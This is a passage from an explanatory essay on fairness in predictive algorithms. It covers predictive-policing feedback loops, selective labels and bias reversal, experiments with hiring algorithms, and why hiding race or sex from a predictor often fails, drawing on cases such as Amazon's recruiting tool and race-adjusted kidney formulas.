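An accurate record would need *λ*ₐ / (*λ*ₐ + *λ*ᵦ). The extra *n* terms cause the error because they make past visits count as evidence of crime. If the two areas have equal crime rates, the urn settles at a random mixture that depends on the balls it started with. If the rates are 10% in the first area and 11% in the second, the officer eventually goes only to the second.

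Based on the Oakland study's figures for the two areas with the most recorded incidents, the busier area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but the urn model assigned it 100%. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not remove it. Ensign and colleagues' remedy is to discard some of the crimes that officers discover, in proportion to how often they patrol each area. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the police would drop 90% of the incidents they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. In the researchers' simulations, the forecasts then settled around the right shares. This result depends on both reported and discovered crimes tracking true crime, which the researchers acknowledge they often do not.

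PredPol and its defenders objected that these studies did not describe the product. The Markup (2021) notes that the Oakland study ran the published algorithm and did not use forecasts PredPol had issued. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, report that the company says it uses neither drug offences nor arrests. They add that vendors expect patrols to deter crime, whereas the simulations assume that patrols only find more of it.

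Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data included reported incidents that led to no arrest, much like PredPol's own data. Lum and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys offered an independent figure for comparison. This answers the objection about arrests fairly well, but it does not show that burglary records are as lopsided as drug crime records, which depend far more on where police look.

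The main field evidence comes from a trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013, which Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analysed in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* Each day, the trial randomly gave officers either an algorithm's or a police analyst's map of twenty small target areas. The racial make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests inside the target areas roughly doubled on algorithm days, but more crime occurred in those areas, and arrests per crime were no higher.

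This is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more racially unequal than analysts' maps did. It is weak evidence about feedback loops, because the same divisions switched methods from day to day, so any slow build-up in the records would have affected both kinds of day. Brantingham and colleagues also say their analysis cannot show whether the arrests were biased to begin with, and that results might be worse for a program that used data on arrests or discretionary offences.

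Victims' reports are not neutral data either. Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime in Bogotá, using a survey that asked residents of each district whether they had been victims and had told the police. In Usaquén, where victims reported 13% of crimes, the algorithm predicted only about 20% of the true number of hot spots. In Kennedy, where they reported 28%, it predicted 126% of the true number. Usaquén would therefore get too little policing. Adjusting for each district's reporting rate brought the totals closer to the truth, but the corrected forecasts often still picked the wrong streets within a district.

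Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, compared PredPol's method with ordinary hot-spot policing, in which police map recent crimes and patrol where they cluster. They simulated 300 days in Baltimore under eight combinations of officer numbers, crime types and reporting. Both approaches produced feedback loops. PredPol's method was more accurate in seven of the eight settings, and in five it had the smallest gap in police presence between Black and White neighbourhoods. But inequality between individual neighbourhoods grew in all eight settings under PredPol's method, and in six under hot-spot maps based on the past month.

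The direction of the bias depended on which crimes were in the data. PredPol's method drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when the researchers gave it only aggravated assaults, and towards White ones in most settings when they gave it all recorded crimes. Semsar and colleagues also found that the drift could ease and then resume as the pattern of reported crime shifted, whereas in the urn model it grows steadily. They treated the city's crime records as complete and assumed that patrols deter nobody, so their simulation cannot show how strong these loops are in practice.

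## When biased data does not produce a biased predictor

The popular saying "bias in, bias out" has exceptions, though some writers state it without any. Zuiderveen Borgesius writes that a system that learns from biased data or a biased sample "will reproduce that bias", but the same passage ends by calling this only a risk. The saying fits the hiring file, where the label is the panel's own decision. But prejudiced decision-makers can also affect data by determining whose outcomes are observed, and this can have the opposite effect on a predictor.

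### Selective labels

A bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail until trial never learns whether that person would have come back to court. Selective labels are outcomes known only for the people whom earlier decision-makers selected. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the recorded outcome as

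*Y* = *Z* × *Y*\*

where *Y*\* is the person's real outcome and *Z* is 1 if anyone observed it and 0 if not. A zero in the column for *Y* can therefore mean a bad outcome or no information, and a predictor will learn different things depending on how engineers treat those zeros.

*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists fields where researchers have found the problem, including medical testing, child welfare, financial auditing, content moderation and wildlife conservation. The problem affects testing as well as training. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a test on the available data measures a predictor's error only among people with recorded outcomes. For example, a bank can check its forecasts for its borrowers but not for the people it refused.

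### A model of police searches

Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, work out what happens when prejudiced police choose whom to search and engineers train a predictor on the results. Let *Y* be 1 if a pedestrian is carrying contraband. The officer sees features that go into the record, *X*, such as the person's age and the time and place of the stop. The officer also sees things that nobody records, *U*, such as how the person behaves. *R* is 1 for Black pedestrians and 0 for white ones. The officer searches whenever

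E[*Y* | *X*, *U*, *R*] ≥ *c* − *τR*

The left side is the chance that the person is carrying contraband, given everything the officer can see. On the right, *c* is the cost of a search, on a scale where finding contraband is worth 1, and *τ* measures prejudice. If *c* = 0.2 and *τ* = 0.1, the officer searches white pedestrians whose risk is at least 20% and Black pedestrians whose risk is at least 10%.

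Suppose, for example, that police stop 200 white and 200 Black pedestrians, all with the same recorded features apart from race. In each group, 100 people behave suspiciously, of whom 30 are carrying contraband, and 100 behave calmly, of whom 10 are carrying it. The true rate of carrying contraband is therefore 20% in both groups. An unprejudiced officer searches only the suspicious people, while a prejudiced officer searches the suspicious white pedestrians and all 200 Black pedestrians. Engineers could train a predictor on the resulting records in three ways.

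| Label and training data | White score | Black score, unprejudiced officer | Black score, prejudiced officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying contraband, among people searched | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Searched, among everyone stopped | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Searched and carrying contraband, among everyone stopped | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

In the top row, prejudice lowers the Black score. The unprejudiced officer searches only people who look risky, so the search records overstate the risk of the whole group. The prejudiced officer also searches calm Black pedestrians, few of whom are carrying anything, and their results bring the average down. Rambachan and Roth prove that, in their model, the more prejudiced the police are, the lower the predicted risk of Black pedestrians, while the predictions for white pedestrians don't change. They call this bias reversal.

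The other two rows show bias inheritance, in which more prejudice raises the score for Black pedestrians. If the label is the search decision, the predictor learns whom the police choose to search. If the engineers count everyone the police didn't search as carrying nothing, the label depends partly on the officer's choice, and extra searches of Black pedestrians produce extra "yes" labels. Rambachan and Roth note that engineers often use the human decision as the label in hiring, and that missing outcomes are commonly filled in with zeros in some medical applications.

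Reversal also happens when prejudice leads to fewer labels instead of more. A manager who demands more of Black applicants hires fewer of them, but those hired are stronger on qualities that the file doesn't record, such as how they came across in person. A predictor trained on the job performance of the people hired will then rate Black applicants more highly than if the manager had been fair. The opposite happens to a group that decision-makers favoured. If a college sets a lower bar for one group of students, that group's average results fall, and a predictor trained on those results will underrate later applicants from the group.

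### The stop-and-frisk simulation

Rambachan and Roth illustrated the theory with records from New York's stop-and-frisk program, under which police could stop, question and search people on the street. The records cover more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches between 2008 and 2013. The researchers kept only the stops that led to a search, since the others don't show whether the person was carrying contraband, and split the remaining stops into two groups.

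They trained a model on one part of the data to predict contraband from the recorded features, race, and the officer's stated reason for the stop. In the other part, they treated people whose predicted risk fell below a threshold as if the police had never searched them. They controlled how much prejudice they added by setting a lower threshold for Black people than for white people. In every version of the data, half of the people counted as searched, and the Black share of those searches ranged from 80% to 95%. Finally, they trained new predictors without the officer's stated reason, which stood in for the unrecorded information *U*.

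As the simulated prejudice grew, the riskier half of the predictions included fewer Black people when the label was contraband among those searched, but more with either of the other two labels. The simulation shows that the theorems hold with a realistic amount of data and real features. It doesn't show how prejudiced New York's police were, because Rambachan and Roth created the prejudice, starting from searches that real officers had chosen to make.

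### What reversal does not show

Bias reversal compares a predictor trained on a prejudiced officer's records with one trained on an unprejudiced officer's records, not with the truth. In the example, the prejudiced officer's records give white pedestrians a score of 0.30 and Black pedestrians 0.20. The true figure is 0.20 for both, so the predictor is unfair to white pedestrians. It could just as easily be unfair to Black pedestrians if, for example, an unprejudiced officer's records had given Black pedestrians a score of 0.50 and prejudice lowered it to 0.40, still above the white score of 0.30. Rambachan and Roth take no position on whether the predictor trained on the prejudiced officer's records is fair, and say only that if it is unfair to Black people, one trained on an unprejudiced officer's searches would be at least as unfair.

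Engineers usually train bail risk scores on what released defendants went on to do. This kind of label can reverse bias, but some unfairness can remain. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) built a conventional score of this type for bail decisions in New York City. It rated Black defendants 2.5 percentage points (8%) riskier than white defendants who were equally likely to miss court or be rearrested.

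To make this comparison, the researchers needed to estimate how often defendants whom judges had kept in jail would have committed misconduct if released. The city assigns bail judges almost at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. If a judge released nearly everyone, the misconduct rate among those released would be close to the rate for the whole mix. The researchers estimated that rate by extrapolating from the most lenient judges. They traced the gap to the features. For example, Black defendants were more likely to have a previous felony conviction than white defendants with the same risk of misconduct, which could happen if police and prosecutors had treated them more harshly in the past. A corrected score removed the gap and reduced the average squared error by 12.1%. But their measure of misconduct includes rearrest, so it depends partly on whom the police watch.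 *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) concludes from theory that a predictor can score otherwise identical applications differently by group even when its label is unbiased.

Reversal also depends on several assumptions that Rambachan and Roth set out. The outcome must be measured without bias. If officers planted evidence on Black pedestrians or ignored what they found on white ones, the labels would be wrong. The prejudice must also work like a taste, so that an officer judges each person's risk correctly, apart from random error, and then applies a lower threshold to one group. An officer who misjudges risk because of a stereotype might produce different data.

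Finally, the decision-maker must know something useful that the file doesn't record. Without such information, the people searched are no riskier than others with the same recorded features. A predictor trained on their outcomes would neither inherit the prejudice nor reverse it, if it had enough cases from each group. The proofs assume unlimited data, but a prejudiced manager may leave very few or no cases from one group.

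### A new label for the hiring example

Suppose the employer finds that all 800 people it hired have performed well in the job. If engineers train a predictor on these people, with "performed well" as the label, it gives every applicant with the credential a score of 1.0, whichever group they belong to. The 200 B applicants whom the panel rejected also score 1.0, because their features are the same as those of the 300 B applicants it hired. If the employer filled its 500 places by lottery among the 1,000 people with the top score, it would hire about 250 from each group. With the predictor trained on the panel's decisions, all 500 places went to group A. The new predictor can't score people without the credential, since the panel never hired any, so the employer must apply that requirement separately.

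The engineers could easily lose this gain. If they trained on all 2,000 applicants and labeled everyone the panel rejected as not performing well, B applicants with the credential would score 300/500 = 0.6, as before. The prejudice could also return through the label if performance were measured by the same managers' ratings. The makers of the health-care predictor also trained on an outcome, cost, but had to replace it because it was a poor measure of need.

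The score of 1.0 is also correct only if the 200 rejected applicants would have done as well as the 300 the panel hired. The predictor would score them 1.0 even if the panel had good grounds for rejecting them, because the 800 rows would look the same. To find out, the employer needs evidence about people the panel would have rejected, which researchers have sought in two studies of real employers.

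### Learning from inconsistent screeners

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, argues that a predictor can improve on prejudiced people's decisions, even when its labels include their prejudice, as long as those decisions are inconsistent. In Cowgill's model, a recruiter repeatedly chooses one of two candidates to interview. The stronger candidate would pass with probability *p*₁ and the weaker with probability *p*₀, but the recruiter prefers the weaker one's type. Random factors such as mood and weather sometimes reverse the choice, so the recruiter picks the stronger candidate a share *q* of the time, where *q* is at most half. The label is 1 for candidates who receive an offer and 0 for everyone else, including those not interviewed. The predictor therefore gives the stronger type a score of *q* × *p*₁ and the weaker type (1 − *q*) × *p*₀, and always picks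 the type with the higher score.

Suppose *p*₁ = 0.6 and *p*₀ = 0.3. If the recruiter picks the stronger candidate 40% of the time, the scores are 0.24 and 0.18, and the predictor always picks the stronger candidate. If the recruiter picks the stronger candidate only 25% of the time, the scores are 0.15 and 0.225, and the predictor never picks the stronger candidate. It is then worse than the recruiter, whose inconsistency sometimes gave the stronger candidate a chance. If the recruiter always follows the prejudice, *q* = 0 and the predictor copies the prejudice exactly.

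Training on this kind of label leads to bias inheritance in Rambachan and Roth's model. That doesn't conflict with Cowgill's result, because Rambachan and Roth compare a predictor trained on prejudiced decisions with one trained on fair decisions, while Cowgill compares a predictor with the prejudiced people it would replace. Even in the favourable case above, the predictor underrates the stronger type, which is twice as likely to pass as the weaker type but scores only a third higher.

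Cowgill then tested a résumé-screening algorithm in a field experiment at a large company hiring software engineers. The company had trained it on several hundred thousand applications from the previous four years, using the same kind of label. The algorithm scored about 40,000 new applicants and estimated that about 800 of them had at least a 10% chance of an offer. The company guaranteed interviews to a randomly chosen half of these applicants and left the other half to its usual human screeners. Neither the interviewers nor the applicants knew about the experiment.

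The screeners would have interviewed about half of the 800 anyway. The comparison therefore depends on roughly another 30%, whom the algorithm approved but the screeners would have rejected. These candidates were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and receive an offer than candidates whom both approved, and 18% more likely to accept one. Once hired, they were more productive by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, measured by the lines of code they added and deleted. The screeners don't appear to have had useful information that the algorithm lacked. When Cowgill combined their ratings with the algorithm's scores, the ratings did not improve the prediction of who would pass.

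This is strong evidence that the algorithm found good candidates whom the screeners missed, but the evidence about prejudice is weaker. Cowgill reports that the algorithm increased the hiring of women, racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges and people without a referral, but the 2020 draft gives no figures for these groups, and its section on the role of noise is empty. The experiment also covered only applicants whom the algorithm scored highly. If past prejudice had pushed some good candidates below the 10% cutoff, they would have gone to the human screeners as usual, and the experiment would not have detected the algorithm's mistake.

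### Exploring applicants the employer knows little about

An employer can set out to learn about the people it usually rejects instead of relying on accidents. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) compares an ordinary predictor with one designed to explore, using 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 firm for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The firm rejected 95% of applicants on their résumés alone and hired about 10% of those it interviewed.

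Both algorithms estimated the chance that an applicant would be hired if interviewed. The researchers trained them only on people the firm had interviewed, because treating everyone else as a failure would mix up the recruiters' choices with the applicants' quality. The ordinary predictor selected the applicants with the highest estimates. The exploring algorithm used the score

estimated chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

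where the uncertainty is larger for people whose features are rare in the training data. For example, an applicant with an estimate of 0.10 and an uncertainty of 0.02 scores about 0.14, while one with an estimate of 0.08 and an uncertainty of 0.06 scores about 0.20. The exploring algorithm would interview the second applicant, and the result would reduce its uncertainty about similar people.

The researchers trained both algorithms on applications from 2016 and 2017. They then simulated choices among the 39,947 applications from January 2018 to April 2019, selecting as many people as the recruiters had. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of all applicants.

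| | Human recruiters | Ordinary predictor | Exploring algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of those selected | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Share of those selected who would be hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |

The ordinary predictor more than halved the Black and Hispanic share, even though its label was an outcome among selected people. One possible reason is that bias reversal requires screeners to use informative details that the data lacks, and these screeners don't seem to have done so. The firm assigned applicants to screeners at random, and people who got past strict screeners were no more likely to be hired than people who got past lenient ones. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the label is a judgement by the firm's managers and may contain the managers' prejudice. Their main explanation is that an ordinary predictor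 favours groups with a proven record and gives no weight to the information gained by interviewing anyone else.

The exploring algorithm's results suggest that many of the Black and Hispanic applicants whom the ordinary predictor passed over were good candidates. If they had kept doing badly in interviews, their share of the algorithm's selections should have fallen over the 16 months, but it did not. The algorithm also did better than a quota that made the ordinary predictor select each group in proportion to its share of applicants. Under the quota, only about 10% of those selected would have been hired. Applicants arrived continuously, and the predictor had to take a fixed number from each batch, however strong or weak the batch was. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and sex from the exploring algorithm's data, the Black and Hispanic share of its selections fell to 14%, still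 above the recruiters' figure.

These figures come from old records, not a live trial. When an algorithm chose someone the firm had never interviewed, the researchers had to estimate the result from similar people who were interviewed, and the algorithm could not learn from that choice. The finding that screeners had no useful hidden information supports these estimates. The study can't show whether the people selected would have done well in the job, because the researchers had performance ratings or promotion records for only a few hundred workers.

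### What decides whether prejudice is inherited

The choice of label matters most. If engineers train a predictor on past decisions, or fill in missing outcomes with zeros, its predictions will become less favourable to a group as the prejudice against that group grows. If they train it on a fairly measured outcome among selected people, its predictions may be unaffected or even become more favourable to the group. The third step of the argument still holds, because a predictor that accurately reproduces prejudiced labels also reproduces the prejudice. But the second step, that past decisions became the labels, is false in some projects.

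The result depends on how the earlier decision-makers behaved as well as on the label, and an employer can examine some of this behavior before building anything. Cowgill recommends a "noise audit", which measures how inconsistent a decision process is. For example, an employer could give several screeners the same applications and see how often they disagree. If they nearly always agree, a predictor trained on their decisions will match those decisions closely in testing but have little chance of correcting any prejudice they share. Engineers who look for projects where the predictor fits past decisions well will therefore tend to choose those where it is least able to correct prejudice.

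## Why hiding race or sex from the predictor usually fails

An employer with no better label than the panel's decisions might delete the race or sex column before training. This has advantages, and it works on some datasets.

### What blindness has in its favour

A blind predictor gives two applicants the same score whenever the rest of their records match. For people who believe that employers should judge each applicant on their own record, this is fair treatment, whatever the totals for each group. The rule is also easy to explain to applicants, who can understand a promise that the program does not use their race, and an inspector can check it by reading the list of features. A program that adds or subtracts points for race needs a longer explanation, which the people who lose by it may never accept. Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues, in *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables*,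 call the practice "a questionable choice" in education, where some researchers have proposed it to make predictions about students fairer.

Leaving out race or sex also looks legally safe. Sharma (2026), who works at the American lender Upstart, writes in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* that firms typically try to avoid disparate treatment by building models without protected attributes. A lender accused of using race can then respond that its predictor never received the borrower's race, although the legal limits on protected attributes are more complicated than that.

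In the hiring example, removing the group column can have the effect its defenders hope for. The only feature left is the credential. The panel hired 800 of the 1,000 applicants who hold it, so all of them score 0.8. If the employer fills 500 places by lottery among them, about 250 go to each group. When the predictor used the group column, all 500 places went to group A.

The panel's prejudice still affects the scores. If all 1,000 applicants could have done the job, each should score 1.0, but the 200 wrongful rejections now lower everyone's score by 0.2 instead of lowering B applicants' scores by 0.4. An employer with a cutoff of 0.9 would hire nobody. Hiding the applicants' group spreads the error evenly, which is fair between the groups but makes the scores no more accurate about who can do the work.

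### How a postcode can replace the group column

Suppose the file also records each applicant's postcode, which shows whether they live in the North or the South of the city. The postcode is irrelevant to the job, and the panel ignored it. But most of group A lives in the North and most of group B in the South, so guessing an applicant's group from their postcode is right for 90% of credentialed applicants.

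| Applicants with the credential | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 450 | 50 |
| Group B | 50 | 450 |
| Hired from group A (100%) | 450 | 50 |
| Hired from group B (60%) | 30 | 270 |
| Score | 480/500 = 0.96 | 320/500 = 0.64 |

With 500 places, the employer hires every applicant who lives in the North and has the credential, 450 from group A and 50 from group B. Group B's share of hires falls from three-eighths under the panel to a tenth under the predictor, even though the predictor was never given the group column. The predictor also makes new errors about individuals, rejecting 50 A applicants who live in the South, all of whom the panel hired.

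A weaker proxy does less damage, but it still does some. If the postcode matches the group for a share *m* of these applicants, the scores are

North: 0.6 + 0.4*m*  South: 1 − 0.4*m*

At *m* = 0.5 the postcode gives no information about the group, and both scores are 0.8. At *m* = 0.6 the scores are 0.84 and 0.76. Even this small difference is enough for a ranking to fill all 500 places from the North, and group B's share falls from 250 to 200.

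Several weak proxies can also combine into a strong one. For example, three features might each match the group for 70% of people and be unrelated to one another within each group. If all three point to group A, the odds that the person belongs to it are (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7 to 1. This is a probability of 93%, higher than the postcode gives. An engineer who checked each feature separately might not worry about any of them.

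### Amazon's recruiting tool

The best-known commercial example is a program Amazon built to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Dastin (2018) reported the story for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, drawing on interviews with five anonymous sources familiar with the project.

In 2014 an Amazon team in Edinburgh began building a program to rate job candidates. The team built 500 models for different jobs and locations, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from résumés Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the program did not rate men and women neutrally for software and other technical jobs. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. It also favoured verbs more common on male engineers'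 résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

Amazon edited the program to treat the penalised terms neutrally. According to Dastin's sources, the program might still have found other ways of sorting candidates that were just as discriminatory. With 50,000 terms available, removing a few obvious ones leaves many others that differ between men's and women's résumés. Executives lost hope in the project, partly because of the bias and partly because the program often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and the company disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

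Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone, and Amazon did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations.

The report does not establish that a predictor learned sexism from Amazon's recruiters, though people often cite the case as proof of this, because it doesn't identify the label the models were trained to predict. If they were trained to score résumés by their resemblance to those of past applicants, a mostly male pool could have produced the penalties even if recruiters had judged every woman fairly. There is better evidence that the word "women's" and the names of two colleges acted as proxies for sex, in place of an explicit column.

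### Tests of blindness in other systems

Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool takes an advertiser's list of people and finds other users who resemble them. After housing groups sued, the company agreed in 2019 to offer a new version for housing, credit and job advertisements. This version ignored age, gender, postcode, religious and political views, and several other profile fields. Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, gave both versions the same lists of 10,000 voters and ran the same advertisement to the resulting audiences. From a list made up entirely of women, the original tool produced an audience that was 96.1% women, and the new version produced one that was 91.2% women. When the researchers used a list of Facebook employees, as an employer seeking similar recruits might, the new version's audience leaned heavily towards men aged 25 to 34.

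Facebook's delivery system added some skew, but it did so to both versions, so the comparison between them is sound. According to the Justice Department's summary of *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Facebook's parent company stopped using the blind tool for housing ads under a settlement in June 2022 and built a new system to reduce racial and other disparities in who sees those ads.

Colleges that predict which students will drop out have had similar results. Education Next (2021) reports that removing demographic features from a model of college completion did not affect its performance, because the strongest predictors, such as grades and credits earned, are correlated with group membership. Fleischman (2021), in *Testing AI fairness in predicting college dropout rate*, describes an audit of another dropout model and calls it the largest audit of a college AI system to that date.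 The audit found no evidence that removing protected attributes made predictions more accurate or fairer.

These studies show that a blind predictor can still tell groups apart, but they don't measure how this interacts with prejudiced labels. To measure this, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, simulated prejudice by switching favourable labels to unfavourable for a chosen share of the disadvantaged group. They then trained blind predictors on the altered data and tested them against the unaltered labels. They also trained a separate model to predict each person's group from the remaining features, and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

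In a set of census records with income above $50,000 as the label, the guesses about sex scored 0.93. Among people who actually had high incomes, the predictor recognised men 8 percentage points more often than women before any labels were changed. The gap grew to 21 points after the researchers switched a fifth of the high-earning women's labels, and to 55 after they switched them all. In two other data sets, the guesses about race scored only about 0.7, and even switching every favourable label produced no statistically significant change in the gap. But hiding race had not protected the predictions in those two sets, because the advantaged group's results also got worse, much as the blind score of 0.8 underrates everyone in the hiring example.

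### When the same fact means different things

Even if no feature reveals the group, a blind predictor must treat each feature the same way for everyone, which is a mistake when one group's records are better than another's.

Family history of cancer is one such feature. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) used data on 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black and the rest White, to predict who would develop colorectal cancer within ten years. Black participants had a slightly higher rate of cancer, but were less likely to report a family history of it (5.9%, against 8.4% of White participants) and more likely to say they didn't know. A "no" from a Black patient is therefore less reassuring, because it may only mean that relatives with cancer were never diagnosed or didn't talk about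 it.

The researchers used an odds ratio to measure how well a reported family history predicts cancer. The ratio compares the odds of cancer for people with and without a reported history, and a ratio of 1 means the report doesn't help prediction. It was 1.74 for White participants and 0.98 for Black participants. A race-blind predictor applied a single ratio of 1.26 to everyone, and it underestimated Black participants' risk and overestimated White participants' risk. A second predictor, which included race, used 1.80 for White participants and 1.02 for Black participants. Black participants made up 74.4% of the half it rated most at risk, compared with 66.1% under the race-blind predictor. If doctors used the second predictor's scores to decide whom to screen, more Black patients would qualify.

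Better use of family history probably explains only part of that shift, because fewer than 7% of participants reported one. The second predictor also estimated that, among people without a reported history, Black participants had 1.38 times the odds of cancer. Zink and colleagues attribute this to several causes, including unequal access to screening and care. Accuracy improved only slightly. On a scale like the one Ceccon and colleagues used, it rose from 0.606 to 0.613 for all participants and from 0.608 to 0.611 for Black participants. The first increase could be due to chance, but the second probably isn't.

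Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) found a larger effect in simulated college admissions. Their data came from a national survey that followed American pupils from 1988 to 2000. They predicted which of the 4,274 white and 469 Black students who had attended a four-year college would have a grade average below 2.75. They then asked how many Black students a college could admit if it was willing to let 14% of its intake fall below that mark.

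| Predictor | Black share of admitted students |
|---|---|
| Blind to race | 7% |
| Blind, after equalising the groups' average school results | 11% |
| Able to see race | 19% |

Compared with the predictor that left out race, the one that used it allowed colleges to admit more Black students at the same academic standard, or the same number at a higher standard. School results related differently to college grades in the two racial groups, and the predictor without race could not account for this. It ranked some Black applicants among the most likely to struggle when the other predictor correctly ranked them in the tenth least likely to struggle. These results come from fewer than 500 Black students, all of whom a college had already admitted, so they may not hold for applicants whom colleges usually reject.

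On the same task, however, Sanchez (2025) concludes in *Predicting College Freshman GPA* that leaving out race and ethnicity does not introduce notable bias and may even improve fairness. Sanchez works for ACT, which sells the admissions test used in the models, and so has an interest in the result. The result is still plausible, because a blind predictor loses more when its features relate to the outcome differently across groups, and test scores may differ less in this way than other school records.

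### Blindness and auditing

Anyone comparing a predictor's results between groups has to know who belongs to which group. The comparison that exposed the health-cost predictor's bias, for example, was possible only because the records included race. An organisation can keep the protected attribute in a separate file for testing while hiding it from the predictor, but many never collect it. Sharma writes that American lenders seldom have it and usually estimate it from surnames and addresses. Sapiezynski and colleagues had the same problem when studying Facebook, which reports the age and gender of an advertisement's audience but not its race.

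Guessing applicants' groups can make an audit understate or overstate a gap. Suppose the employer has deleted the group column and an auditor treats everyone in the North as A and everyone in the South as B. Among credentialed applicants, the panel hired 100% of group A and 60% of group B, a gap of 40 points, but the auditor would find 96% and 64%, a gap of 32. The blind predictor with 500 places hired 90% of group A and 10% of group B, a gap of 80 points, but the auditor would find 100% and 0%, a gap of 100.

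The auditor could also miss a gap entirely. If the employer hired 250 people from each area but took group A applicants first, it would hire 300 people from group A and 200 from group B, but the auditor would see an equal split. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves more generally that results can be unrelated to a person's guessed group and still depend on their real one.

### Removing the proxies as well

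A defender of hiding race or sex could argue that the engineers should have deleted the postcode too, and in the hiring example that is right. Everyone with the credential would score 0.8 again, and the employer would lose nothing, because the postcode had no bearing on the work. Ceccon and colleagues found that deleting the features most closely tied to the group, one by one, weakened the effect of biased labels in real data too.

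Features that reveal the group are hard to remove when they also matter for the decision. If half as many applicants from group B as from group A held a credential the job requires, the credential would be a proxy for group membership, but an employer who ignored it would hire people who can't do the job. Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes Barocas and Selbst's warning that withholding such features often removes criteria with "demonstrable and justifiable relevance to the decision at hand".

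Engineers also need a rule for what counts as a proxy. Some lenders sort their features into green, yellow and red lists, according to research that Sharma cites, but regulators have given them no firm figure for where to draw the lines. A natural rule is to flag any feature if, say, 95% of the people who share one of its values belong to the same group. Sharma shows that this rule is far more lenient towards features that reveal small groups. If a group makes up half the population, a value reaches 95% when it is 19 times as common inside the group as outside. For a group that makes up 3%, it must be about 614 times as common. Sharma would instead use the same ratio for every group. The choice of ratio still matters, because living in the North is only 9 times as common in group A as in group B. A cutoff of 19 would therefore not flag postcode, even though group B lost 200 of its 250 places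 because of it.

Engineers can sometimes alter a proxy instead of deleting it. For example, the length of a borrower's credit history helps predict repayment but can also reveal age. A lender could cap the recorded length so that very long histories no longer identify older people. Sharma automates this with a program that adjusts each person's value for a feature based on their other features. In tests on artificial and public data, the adjusted features revealed less about a person's group, and using them gave better predictions than leaving those features out. The method adjusts one feature at a time, so several adjusted features together may still reveal the group.

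### Harm from using race

Medicine also provides the strongest example of harm from using race. Doctors use age, sex and the level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. For years the usual American formulas also adjusted for race. SRTR, the American registry of transplant recipients, explains that a Black patient received a higher estimate, which indicates healthier kidneys, than a non-Black patient with the same creatinine, age and sex. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* puts the adjustment at 15.9%.

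Patients not yet on dialysis could start earning waiting time for a transplant once their estimated kidney function fell to 20. The race adjustment multiplied a Black patient's estimate by 1.159, so an estimate of 18 became about 20.9 and the patient had to wait until the disease got worse. The national transplant network banned the race-based formulas in July 2022, and from January 2023 it required hospitals to find the affected patients and credit them with the lost time. More than 21,000 Black candidates gained a median of 1.7 years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Mass General Brigham's *National Policy Associated with Increased Kidney Transplants for Black Patients* summarises a study that linked the policy to 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates.

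It is less clear whether dropping race made the estimates themselves more accurate. *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI* found that accuracy improved in most studies. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* describes one American study in which a formula refitted without race still had a modest bias, and another in which leaving race out made the estimates clearly worse. Both studies favoured a different blood marker, cystatin C, because formulas based on it were equally accurate whatever the patient's race. Race had been compensating for a weakness in creatinine, so formulas based on the better marker did not need it.

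The cancer and kidney predictors both used race to change how a measurement was interpreted. This moved Black patients closer to care in the cancer case but held them back from it in the kidney case. Showing that race improves a prediction is therefore not enough to justify using it. Engineers also have to work out what will happen to the people whose scores change.

### The objection from equal treatment

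Some people would reject a race-aware predictor even if it were more accurate and helped the disadvantaged group. In the college simulation, two applicants with identical school records can receive different predictions because one is Black. Anti-discrimination rules were meant to stop people being treated differently by race, and a principle that permits this when the statistics favour a group seems also to permit it when they don't. American law has moved towards this view in admissions, where, according to *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means*, the Supreme Court has invalidated the use of race.

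The usual answer is that a blind predictor also wrongs individuals. A strong Black applicant whom it wrongly rates as likely to fail loses a place because the program applied a pattern that holds mainly for white students. The two sides disagree about whether equal treatment means applying the same formula to everyone or judging everyone equally well, which no measurement can settle.

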